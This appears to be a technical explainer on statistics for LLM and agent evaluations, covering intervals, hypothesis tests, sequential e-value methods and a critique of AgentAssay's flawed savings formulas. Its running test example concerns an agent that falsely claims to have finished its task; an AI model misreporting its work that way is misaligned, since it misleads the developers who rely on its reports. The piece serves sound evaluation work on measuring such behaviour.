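The usual 95% interval assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how badly this interval can fail on small benchmarks. If a model passes all 20 items, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. If it passes 1 of 30, the interval runs from −3% to 10%. In simulations with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the data also fell short of 95%.

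For independent pass/fail scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate and $z$ is 1.96. This gives 84–100% for 20 passes out of 20, and 0.6–17% for 1 out of 30.

The Wilson formula doesn't apply directly to a multi-fidelity estimate, whose usual interval can be too narrow in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a cheap grader passes 60% of 1,000 answers and agrees with an expert on all 30 that both have graded. The estimated variance of the correction is then zero, and the usual interval is 60% plus or minus 3 points. But 30 agreements in a row are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 11%.

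With a pass/fail proxy, the evaluator can instead estimate the expert's pass rate separately for answers the proxy passed and answers it failed. If the proxy passed 18 of the 30 answers and failed 12, a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives a margin of about 8 points instead of 3.

### Related items

Standard errors can also be too small because items are related, like the DROP questions that share a passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. Miller's remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which adds the products of the deviations for each pair of items in the same group:

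$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i\ne j}(s_{i,t}-\bar s)(s_{j,t}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $t$. If items in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are positive on average and the standard error grows. Suppose 200 items form 40 groups of five, and scores within a group correlate at 0.5. The variance is then three times what the simple formula gives, so a standard error of 3.2 points becomes 5.6, and the 200 items give about as much precision as 67 independent ones.

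The evaluator should select whole groups for the expensive system and keep each group together when splitting the data for cross-fitting. Otherwise, items from the same passage end up on both sides of the split, so the two sides are no longer independent. A pilot of 30 questions about six passages also gives a less precise estimate of the correlation than the table of pilot sizes suggests.

Clustered standard errors need many groups to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, confidence intervals based on these standard errors were still too narrow when there was little data. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size.

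## Building a valid hypothesis test from cheap and expensive runs

Many evaluations inform a decision. For example, a developer may delay a release if an agent falsely claims to have finished its task in more than 5% of runs. An agent with an acceptable rate can still misbehave unusually often in a small sample, so the developer needs a rule that limits how often chance leads to the wrong decision.

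### False alarms and missed detections

A hypothesis test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which the evaluator keeps unless the data provide strong evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is 5% or lower. Rejecting it when it is true is a false alarm, and α is the highest false-alarm rate the evaluator will accept, often 0.05. This α is unrelated to the control-variate coefficient in earlier formulas, which is written as $b$ below.

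If the true rate is 10% and the evaluator keeps the null hypothesis, the result is a missed detection, which has probability β. The *power* of the test is 1 − β. Power is always defined for a particular effect size. A test that detects a 10% rate nine times in ten would detect a 6% rate less than one time in five.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which conclusion requires evidence. Suppose the evaluator has 200 runs and sets α at 0.05. If the null hypothesis is that the rate of false claims is at most 5%, the evaluator can reject it and conclude that the rate is above 5% after 16 or more false claims. To certify that the rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs the opposite null hypothesis, that the rate is at least 5%, and can reject it only if there are four or fewer false claims. Between 5 and 15 false claims, neither conclusion is justified.

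### The multi-fidelity test

The test divides the distance between the two-level estimate $\hat\mu$ and the threshold $\tau$ by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat\mu - \tau}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu) = \sigma_{hi}\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{m}}$$

If the true rate equals the threshold, $z$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if $z$ exceeds this critical value, $z_\alpha$.

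Suppose an agent's logs contain 2,000 transcripts. An expert reads a random 200 and finds false claims in 14, or 7%. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so $z$ is only 1.1, and the expert's verdicts alone don't show that the rate is above 5%. A cheap grader flags 200 of the 2,000 transcripts, including 16 of the expert's 200, and 12 of those 16 are correct. Its rate is 10% overall but 8% on the shared transcripts, so the expert's sample probably contained too few false claims. The correlation between the two graders' verdicts is 0.79 and the best $b$ is 0.74, which raises the estimate to 8.5% and lowers the standard error to 1.2 points. This raises $z$ to 2.9, so the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis. The graders disagree on only six transcripts, so this standard error is rough, and for much rarer behaviours the normal approximation is unreliable.

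To detect an effect of size $\delta$ with power 1 − β, the evaluator needs $\delta$ to be at least $z_\alpha + z_\beta$ standard errors. Combining this with the variance ratio $R$ gives the budget:

$$B = R\cdot\frac{c\,\sigma_{hi}^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The fraction is the cost of a test that uses only expensive runs, so using the proxy multiplies that cost by $R$. If the budget stays the same, the smallest detectable effect shrinks to $\sqrt{R}$ times its size without the proxy.

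Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate, with α at 0.05 and β at 0.10, takes about 221 expensive runs, or \$442 at \$2 each. With the proxy from the \$400 example, $R$ is 0.61 and the same test costs about \$268. Spending the full \$442 with the proxy lowers the smallest detectable excess over the threshold from 5 percentage points to about 3.9.

The test depends on an accurate standard error. When nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only 87% of the time, as they did for Mani and colleagues' 20 protein labels, the matching two-sided test has a false-alarm rate of 13%, not 5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. An error of that size would raise a two-sided false-alarm rate from 5% to between 24% and 43%. The drift paper's method checks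 for such problems by running the whole test on two samples from the same unchanged model. If the test finds a difference much more often than α allows, something is wrong with it.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. An evaluator who tests 20 independent behaviours at α = 0.05 has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if every true rate is exactly at its threshold. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with α/20, the next with α/19 and so on.

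### Certifying a system through the grader's error rates

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a different threshold test for language models. People label a small set of answers to estimate a cheap grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), where a positive now means an answer flagged as a failure. The evaluator then converts the tolerated failure rate $\tau$ into the flag rate that it would produce:

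$$\tau' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\tau$$

The system passes if the grader's flag rate on a large set of answers is below $\tau'$ by a margin that covers sampling error and the uncertainty in the two error rates.

For low tolerances, that second part can be very large. Suppose the grader flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, so a 5% failure tolerance corresponds to a 14% flag rate. With 200 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, the margin is about 3.6 points, nearly all from uncertainty about the false positive rate. If a system fails 2% of the time, the grader flags 11.6% of its answers, but passing requires a flag rate below about 10.4%. This system would pass about 29% of the time. A test using only the 200 human labels would pass it about 63% of the time.

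The two-level correction is safer because its coefficient depends on how useful the grader is. This grader's verdicts correlate with the human labels at only 0.35, so the correction would be small, but it could still cut the variance by up to 12%. In experiments by Feng and colleagues on toxic comments and unsafe answers, tests based on PPI usually had more power than their method, especially with poor graders. They argue that their method compensates by showing which kind of grading error is causing the problem. With few human labels, its false-certification rate may not be exactly 5%, because the proof relies on normal approximations.

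### Comparing two versions of a system

Developers more often want to know whether an update has made a system worse. The null hypothesis is then that the new version's success rate is no lower, and the test looks for a *performance regression*, a real drop after a change. If each version attempts its own random items, the number of runs per version is

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

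where $p$ is the success rate and $\delta$ the drop to detect. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. With a success rate of 80%, a drop of 10 points, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1.645+1.282)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 274$$

The two versions need 548 runs in total, which cost \$1,096 at \$2 each. Detecting a drop of 5 points would take four times as many runs.

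Giving both versions the same items reduces this number, because an item's difficulty affects both scores and cancels in their difference. If the two versions' scores have correlation $r$, the required number of items is multiplied by $1-r$, so 137 shared items are enough when $r = 0.5$.

Pairing removes differences in difficulty but not the luck of each run. Miller gives a formula that separates the two:

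$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the two versions' true success rates, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances due to chance, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs per item. The formula uses α/2 because the test covers changes in either direction.

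Suppose success rates vary uniformly across items and correlate at 0.5 between versions, so that $\omega^2$ is 1/12 and each luck term is 1/6. With 198 items and 80% power, a paired test can detect a difference of 12.9 points with one run per item and 6.8 points with ten. Miller's figures are 13.2 and 7.5 because the example uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, although its assumptions give 1/12. Repeated runs help a paired comparison more than a single average because most of the noise left after pairing is luck. Wang found that averaging many answers per question can let a paired test detect differences several times smaller.

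### Why the changes have to correlate

A proxy can reduce the cost of a comparison further. Suppose the update changes an agent's instructions. The evaluator runs the old and new instructions with the expensive model on $n$ items and with a small model on $m$ items, including the same $n$. Let $d$ be the new score minus the old one on a given item. The estimated change is

$$\hat\Delta = \bar d^{\,hi}_n + b\left(\bar d^{\,lo}_m - \bar d^{\,lo}_n\right)$$

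This is the two-level estimator again, with changes in place of scores. The earlier formulas still hold, but $\rho$ is now the correlation between the change in the expensive model's score and the change in the small model's. This correlation can be near zero even if the scores are strongly correlated.

For example, suppose that with the old instructions the expensive model passes 800 of 1,000 items, and the small model passes 780 of those 800 and no others. Their scores correlate at 0.94. The new instructions omit a final check, and the expensive model now fails 30 items that both models used to pass. The small model stops following the required format on 30 other items that both used to pass, and fails those. The two models' scores under the new instructions still correlate at 0.78, but their changes in score correlate at −0.03, because no item changed for both models.

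An evaluator who planned this comparison with a correlation of 0.94 and a cost ratio of 0.05 would expect to save 70%. They would plan about 12 cheap runs per expensive run, and the cheap runs would take 38% of the budget while providing almost no information. If the evaluator also used the coefficient that suits the scores, the variance would be almost three times that of an expensive-only comparison.

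A small pilot is unlikely to reveal the problem. Each model changes on only 3% of the items, so a pilot of 30 items would contain about one change per model. Comparisons between earlier versions would be more informative if the developer has kept those versions' item-by-item scores.

Random outputs make the problem worse, because subtracting one score from another removes the difficulty they share but combines the noise from both runs. Suppose noise adds a variance of 0.09 to each run, and the update's effect on the chance of success has a variance of 0.02 across items. The measured change then has a variance of 0.20, and only a tenth of it comes from the update. Even a proxy that gave the exact change in the chance of success for every item would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the measured change. A proxy with as much noise as the measured change would reach at most 0.10. Sharing random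 numbers between versions, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues do, can reduce the noise in the difference.

A cheap grader that scores the same transcripts as the trusted grader isn't limited by luck, but it can agree on which version is better and still misjudge by how much. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a language model's ratings with one person's on 20 pairs of code samples, each pair showing code before and after an AI system tidied it. Both graders preferred the tidied version in at least 18 pairs, and their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet the model's ratings showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the person's. We can't tell from the study which grader was closer to the truth. If the person is the trusted grader, an estimate from the model alone would be far too high, but the two-level correction would cancel the exaggeration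 and need only a smaller coefficient.

MultiPPI, by Cowen-Breen and colleagues, can also plan comparisons. The user sets the target to a difference between two averages, and the optimiser selects which combinations of versions and graders to run. The weights on the trusted scores add up to 1 for the new version and −1 for the old one, and the weights on each cheap source add up to 0.

A hypothesis test can require more scores than an estimate. Zhang and colleagues skip grading when two versions give identical answers, because the scores cancel. But suppose the old version answers A and then B on two runs of a prompt, while the new one answers B and then A. The average difference in score is zero whatever A and B score, so we can estimate it without grading either answer. Its standard error depends on how far apart the two scores are, so we have to grade both answers to run the test.

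### Correcting an estimate or combining p-values

There is another way to use a proxy in a comparison, which is to test the two systems separately and combine the results. A *p-value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Fisher's method combines two of them through

$$X = -2\left(\ln p_{hi} + \ln p_{lo}\right)$$

If both null hypotheses are true and the p-values are independent, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and values above 9.49 occur 5% of the time. *AgentAssay* uses a weighted version of this.

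The combined null hypothesis is that neither system got worse, so rejecting it shows only that at least one did. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) makes the same point about tests on several datasets, where rejection shows only that one algorithm beats another on at least one of them.

Suppose new instructions lower the small model's success rate but don't affect the expensive model's. The expensive model passes 80 of 100 items with the old instructions and 81 of 100 with the new, so the p-value for a drop is 0.57. The small model's success rate falls from 60% to 52% over 1,000 items, with a p-value of 0.00015. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.0009. The evaluator would report a regression in a system whose performance hasn't changed, and repeating the experiment would usually give the same result. More runs of the small model would make this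 false alarm more likely.

With the same data, the mean-zero correction instead uses only the difference between the small model's two averages, so the null hypothesis is still about the expensive model, however the small one behaves. If the small model dropped 8 points on all 1,000 items and 9 points on the shared 100, the difference is 1 point, and a coefficient of 0.3 raises the expensive model's estimate from +1.0 to +1.3 points.

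Combining p-values can also hide a real regression. If the expensive model's p-value is 0.03 and the small model's is 0.7, the combined value is 0.10, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

*Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) explains that Fisher's method also needs independent p-values. However, a proxy is useful only if its results correlate with the expensive ones. If the two p-values were always identical, Fisher's method would raise false alarms 9.3% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Bonferroni's method, which rejects if either p-value is below α/2, is valid under any dependence, but it tests the same combined hypothesis as Fisher's method.

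That hypothesis is the right one, for example, for a developer who wants to know whether new instructions cause trouble for any model in a product line. The developer could combine p-values and then investigate which model was affected. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar test more broadly whether a change to the prompt or the model has any effect on the distribution of answers. They compare how similar the original answers are to one another with how similar they are to the new ones, then shuffle answers between the two sets to see how large a difference chance would produce. The test needs no grader, but in their experiments it detected only 2% to 23% of real changes, depending on the model, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

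### Testing while the results arrive

All these tests fix the number of runs in advance. This can waste runs, because an agent that makes false claims in half of its first 20 runs clearly exceeds a 5% threshold. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control, checks the evidence after every run. For each run, it divides the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, then multiplies these ratios together.

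When the test compares a rate of 10% with one of 5%, each false claim doubles the ratio (0.10/0.05), and each run without one multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90/0.95). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the evaluator stops and accepts the higher rate if the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, or 18, and accepts the lower rate if it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, about 0.105. Five false claims in the first ten runs are enough to stop, and so are 42 runs with none. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 115 runs on average if the true rate is 10% and 120 if it is 5%, compared with 221 for the fixed test. If the true rate is about 7%, the average rises to about 174, and a single test can take more than 221 runs.

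An evaluator can't get the same saving by repeating an ordinary test as runs accumulate and stopping at the first significant result, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. A two-sided 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 14% when applied at five evenly spaced points, and about 25% when applied at 20. If the evaluator tests after every run and sets no limit on the number of runs, a false alarm is certain eventually.

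The simplest remedy is to plan the looks and use a stricter p-value limit at each one. With five looks, a limit of 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This works with the multi-fidelity $z$ if the evaluator fixes the coefficient beforehand and each batch contains the same mix of expensive and cheap runs.

An *anytime-valid* test remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The equivalent for estimates is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

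### Prediction-powered e-values

Wald's ratio requires the exact probability of each result, which is easy to calculate for one pass/fail score but not for pairs of expensive and cheap ones. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) avoids this problem by using *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 1 in 20, so an evaluator who rejects at 20 can stop at any time and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

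Wald's ratio is one such e-value. At a true rate of 5%, its expected multiplier per run is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1. Let $e(h_i)$ be the multiplier from the expensive score on run $i$ and $e(\ell_i)$ the one from the cheap score. The evaluator buys the expensive score with probability $\pi_i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The prediction-powered multiplier is

$$e_i = e(\ell_i) + \frac{I_i}{\pi_i}\left[e(h_i) - e(\ell_i)\right]$$

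It has the same expected value as $e(h_i)$, so the test is valid for the expensive score however inaccurate the cheap score is. Poor predictions only make the product grow more slowly when the null hypothesis is false. The evaluator can retrain the cheap grader or change the buying probability during the test, based on the results so far.

The evaluator must collect expensive scores often enough that the product can never become negative. If the multiplier has lower limit $a$ and upper limit $b$, the probability of collecting an expensive score must be at least $1 - a/b$. For limits of 0.947 and 2, that is 53%. Smaller bets allow a lower probability but need more runs.

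| Multipliers without and with a false claim | Lowest buying probability | Runs to reach 20 | Expensive scores bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.947 and 2, every score bought | – | 145 | 145 |
| 0.947 and 2 | 53% | 145 | 76 |
| 0.979 and 1.40 | 30% | 207 | 62 |
| 0.995 and 1.10 | 9.6% | 627 | 60 |

The table assumes a true rate of 10% and a cheap grader that is always right. Even then, the test needs about 60 expensive scores, a reduction by a factor of 2.4 at most. Csillag and colleagues report cutting data-collection costs by factors of 100 to 1,000 in some of their case studies, which include monitoring whether a deployed model's risk stays below a safe level. Reductions that large are possible only when the baseline is labelling everything in a long data stream, which is far more labelling than a test like this one needs.

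In practice, the cheap grader sometimes flags a run that the expensive score shows to have no false claim. If the evaluator is buying expensive scores at the lowest allowed probability, one such result makes the multiplier exactly zero, and the test's running product stays at zero for all later runs. The evaluator should therefore buy expensive scores somewhat more often than the minimum.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds a confidence sequence from the same components, adding an interval for the average cheap score to an interval for the gap between the cheap and trusted scores. An evaluator can therefore stop as soon as one system is clearly better than the rest. The interval for the gap widens quickly if the probability of collecting a trusted score can be very low.

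*CELEUS* (2026) tests how many labels such methods save on language models. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters served as proxies for larger ones, and the method chose which answers to check partly by how uncertain they were. It needed 3,242 labels to get an anytime-valid interval 5 points wide on MMLU, compared with 8,144 for a standard anytime-valid method. The savings on two other datasets were similar. But this design saves only labels, because the larger model has to answer every question in the pool first. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most 1,537 labels if the evaluator fixes the sample size beforehand, so being able to stop at any time added more labels than the proxy saved.

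In a simulation in the same paper, an earlier method without that protection, Cer-Eval, stopped when its own 95% interval was narrow enough. The interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*. Cer-Eval also uses the same scores to group the items and to calculate the interval, which its guarantee doesn't allow for.

Stopping early also saves less when the difference between models is small. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that two models with similar scores may need almost the full benchmark. To rank many models at once, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) runs the whole benchmark repeatedly and adds a pairwise ranking once the evidence for it is strong enough. The probability of making any false ranking is at most α, no matter how many passes are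 run.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

AISI's open-source tool, optstop, instead decides when to stop from the width of Bayesian intervals, which it tracks for each item and for each combination of model and task (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). By default, it stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide, whatever the score is. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. For success rates below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five to avoid stopping before a rare success can appear.

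Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of scoring type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. Every evaluation ran to the end, and the tool recorded when it would have stopped, so the early and final scores came from the same runs.

| Type of score | Planned runs saved | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 59–84% | 73% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% |
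| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% |

The average saving was 81%, and the early scores differed from the final ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Savings were largest for continuous scores because each one carries more information than a pass or fail. Scores near the middle of the scale needed more runs than very high or low ones. AISI recommends trying the tool on finished evaluations first, then running it in the background before allowing it to stop an evaluation. Items must be in random order, since otherwise the first ones may be easier or harder than the rest.

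The tool uses no proxy and isn't a hypothesis test. Its stopping rule controls the width of the interval, not the false-alarm rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations with pass/fail scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An evaluator who declared a difference whenever a threshold fell outside such an interval would have a false-alarm rate of about 20%, not the nominal 6%.

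## The AgentAssay proposal for testing agents with a cheaper model

*AgentAssay*, which Varun Pratap Bhardwaj released in March 2026 as a paper with a Python library, uses multi-fidelity Monte Carlo to test AI agents for regressions, which are drops in performance after a developer changes an agent's prompt, tools, model or control code. The paper estimates that thorough testing costs \$25,000 to \$75,000 per release, based on 50 test scenarios with 100 runs each, at \$5 to \$15 per run of a complex agent.

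Smaller tests are often inconclusive. A scenario passes if the confidence interval for the agent's pass rate lies above a threshold, fails if it lies below, and is inconclusive if the interval includes the threshold. If the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval is 79–96% and the verdict is inconclusive. An agent with the same 90% pass rate needs about 200 runs to get a verdict of pass.

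The paper's multi-fidelity step replaces some runs of the expensive target model with runs of a cheaper one, such as GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o. The paper combines this step with four other techniques: comparing how the agent behaves as well as whether it passes, adjusting the number of runs to the agent's variability, reusing stored runs, and starting each test from the results of earlier ones.

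### Behavioural fingerprints

An agent's behavior can change in important ways without affecting its pass rate. *AgentAssay and the Regression Testing Gap* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, describes an agent that, after a one-line edit to its instructions, takes 40% more steps and calls its tools in the wrong order but still passes every test.

To catch such changes, AgentAssay converts each run into a *behavioural fingerprint*, a list of numbers describing what the agent did. The fingerprint records how often the agent used each tool and each type of action, how many steps it took, how deeply it nested its tool calls, and how long and complex its output was. It also records whether errors occurred, how often the agent recovered from them, and what the run cost. The software uses 14 numbers per run.

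Hotelling's $T^2$ test, a version of the t-test for lists of numbers, then compares the average fingerprints of the old and new versions:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_b\,n_c}{n_b+n_c}\,(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)^\top S^{-1}(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)$$

Here $\bar f_b$ and $\bar f_c$ are the average fingerprints over $n_b$ baseline runs and $n_c$ runs of the new version. The matrix $S$ contains the variances and covariances of the fingerprint's numbers between runs, so a difference in a number counts for more if that number normally varies little.

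This test detects change in any direction. An agent that completes the same tasks in half as many steps would trigger it as readily as one that needs twice as many. The fingerprint, as defined, doesn't include whether the run passed. A developer who has just rewritten an agent's instructions expects some change in behaviour, and can't conclude from an alarm that performance has dropped.

The paper also gives two incompatible formulas for the number of runs this test needs. Suppose the fingerprint has five effective dimensions, α is 0.05, β is 0.10, and the shift to detect is half a standard deviation. The first formula gives 209 runs. The second, which sets the "adaptive budget", gives 5 for an agent with little variation between runs. The second formula multiplies by the variance of the fingerprints, although a shift measured in standard deviations already accounts for the variance. Even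 a test of a single number would need about 69 runs per version to detect that shift.

The software budgets more than 5 runs. After ten calibration runs, it sets a minimum of 15 and adds a 45% safety margin, so any sufficiently stable agent gets a budget of 22 runs. The paper's multi-fidelity example starts from that number.

### The claimed savings

For a correlation of at least 0.6 and a cost ratio $w$ of at most 0.1, the paper states that a multi-fidelity test costs at most this fraction of a test on the target model alone:

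$$1-\rho^2+\rho^2 w$$

At $w = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.424 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.271 for a correlation of 0.9. These fractions correspond to the claimed savings of 2.4 and 3.7 times.

The proof in the appendix starts from the two-level estimator, using the correlation as its coefficient, but ends with a different formula, $1-\rho^2+\rho^2\sqrt{w}$. The table compares both formulas with the standard variance ratio $R$, which is also the fraction of the cost needed for equal precision.

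| Correlation | Cost ratio w | Main text | Appendix | Standard formula | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 2.2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 3.6 times |

The appendix uses its formula to derive the advertised savings for a cost ratio of 0.01, but then quotes them for 0.1. They are nearly right for a proxy that costs a hundredth as much as the target model, but far too high for one that costs a tenth as much. At the weakest correlation the paper allows, 0.6, a proxy with a cost ratio of 0.1 would save 2% of the budget rather than the claimed 32%.

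Multiplying out the standard formula shows what the main text leaves out:

$$R = 1-\rho^2+\rho^2 w + 2\rho\sqrt{w\,(1-\rho^2)}$$

The last term is missing. At a correlation of 0.8 and a cost ratio of 0.1, it adds 0.30, and including it reduces the saving from 2.4 times to 1.4 times.

An example shows the error. Suppose we replace 100 target runs with 36 target runs and 64 proxy runs, 36 of them on the same inputs as the target runs. At a cost ratio of 0.1, this costs 42.4% as much, exactly the fraction in the main text. But by the two-level variance formula, the new estimate has twice the variance of the estimate from 100 target runs, so most of the saving comes from accepting less precision.

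The appendix also splits the budget incorrectly. For equal standard deviations, it gives the best number of proxy runs per target run as $\rho/\sqrt{w}$, which omits the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ from the denominator. In the same example, this gives 2.5 proxy runs per target run instead of 4.2. With this split, the appendix's own variance formula gives a cost fraction of 0.77, only slightly worse than the best possible 0.73 but well above the 0.56 that the appendix reports.

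Using the correlation as the coefficient can do more harm with fingerprints than with pass/fail scores, because some of the numbers in a fingerprint have very different scales for the two models. If the standard deviation of the cost per run in dollars is 15 times as large for the target model as for the proxy, the best coefficient is 15 times the correlation. Using the correlation alone would then achieve only about 13% of the possible reduction in variance, unless the software first puts both models' costs on the same scale.

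### Five target runs in place of 22

The main text justifies its cost formula by counting an "effective sample size":

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_e + \rho^2 n_c$$

where $n_e$ is the number of target runs and $n_c$ the number of proxy runs. Each proxy run counts as a fixed fraction of a target run, however many there are already, so the total can grow without limit. In the two-level estimator, the total can't exceed $n_e/(1-\rho^2)$.

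If the paper's rule were right, the cheapest plan would usually contain no target runs, so the test would measure only the proxy. At a correlation of 0.8, 156 proxy runs would count as 100 target runs, for 16% of the cost when $w$ is 0.1. That saving is larger than the one the paper claims.

The paper's worked example is a customer-support agent that costs \$0.15 per run with GPT-4o and \$0.01 with GPT-4o-mini. The correlation between the two models is 0.82. Running 50 scenarios 100 times each on GPT-4o costs \$750. The five techniques together reduce this to \$11.10, as the next table shows.

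| Step | Runs on each live scenario | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 50 scenarios | 100 target | \$750.00 |
| Stored runs cover 35 scenarios, leaving 15 | 100 target | \$225.00 |
| Adaptive budget | 22 target | \$49.50 |
| Multi-fidelity | 5 target, 17 proxy | \$13.80 |
| Start from earlier results | 4 target, 14 proxy | \$11.10 |

The multi-fidelity step cuts the cost by a factor of 3.6 and supposedly keeps the precision of 22 target runs. It fails even by the paper's own rule, under which 5 target and 17 proxy runs count as 16.4. By the standard formula, they are worth

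$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-0.82^2}{5}+\dfrac{0.82^2}{17}} \approx 9.5$$

target runs, and no number of additional proxy runs could raise this above about 15. If 22 target runs gave a power of 90%, the replacement would have a power of only about 61%. Matching the original precision would take about 10 target runs and 55 proxy runs, at \$2.05 per scenario instead of \$0.92. The real saving from this step would then be a factor of 1.6.

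Even 1.6 is too high for this design, because it assumes that the two models' scores are correlated across repeated runs of one scenario. Those runs share a fixed input and differ only by chance, so the scores of two models that run independently are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.82 measured across different scenarios would reflect the differences between scenarios, which don't help when one scenario is repeated.

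Applying the correction with a coefficient of 0.82 would then only add noise. If both models' scores have the same variance, the 5 target and 17 proxy runs together would give an estimate about as precise as 3.4 target runs alone. Averaging over all 15 scenarios wouldn't help, because every scenario appears in the same proportion in both of the proxy's averages. The differences between scenarios therefore cancel, leaving only random variation between runs.

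The method could work if the developer had a large bank of scenarios, ran the proxy on all of them and ran the target model on a random subset. For a comparison of two versions, the correlation that matters would be between the proxy's change from one version to the other and the target model's change. The paper instead averages the correlations between the separate numbers in the two models' fingerprints. Two models may call the same tools in the same order and still respond differently to a new prompt.

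### The combined p-value

The estimator in the appendix corrects the target model's average, but the main text bases its verdict on a different calculation. It tests the two models separately and combines their p-values, $p_e$ for the target and $p_c$ for the proxy:

$$X = -2\left[\rho\ln p_c + (1-\rho)\ln p_e\right]$$

The paper compares $X$ with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, as in Fisher's method. That distribution belongs to the unweighted sum, whose mean is 4 if neither version has got worse. The weights here add up to 1, so the mean of $X$ is only

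$$2\rho + 2(1-\rho) = 2$$

The limit of 9.49 is therefore much too high. With independent p-values and a correlation of 0.8 in the weights, a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm only about 0.35% of the time. Even if the two p-values were always identical, the rate would be 0.9%. With independent p-values, the limit would have to be about 5.25 to give a false alarm rate of 5%.

The test's low false-alarm rate causes it to miss real regressions. The weights make this worse, because at a correlation of 0.8 the proxy's evidence counts four times as much as the target's. If the proxy shows nothing unusual, with a p-value of 0.5, the target's p-value must be below about one in a billion to trigger an alarm. But if the target's p-value is 0.5, a proxy p-value of 0.002 is enough. As the correlation approaches 1, the target's weight approaches zero.

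The paper notes that the software uses Stouffer's method instead and describes it as asymptotically equivalent. Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a z-score and combines them:

$$Z = \frac{a_e z_e + a_c z_c}{\sqrt{a_e^2 + a_c^2}}$$

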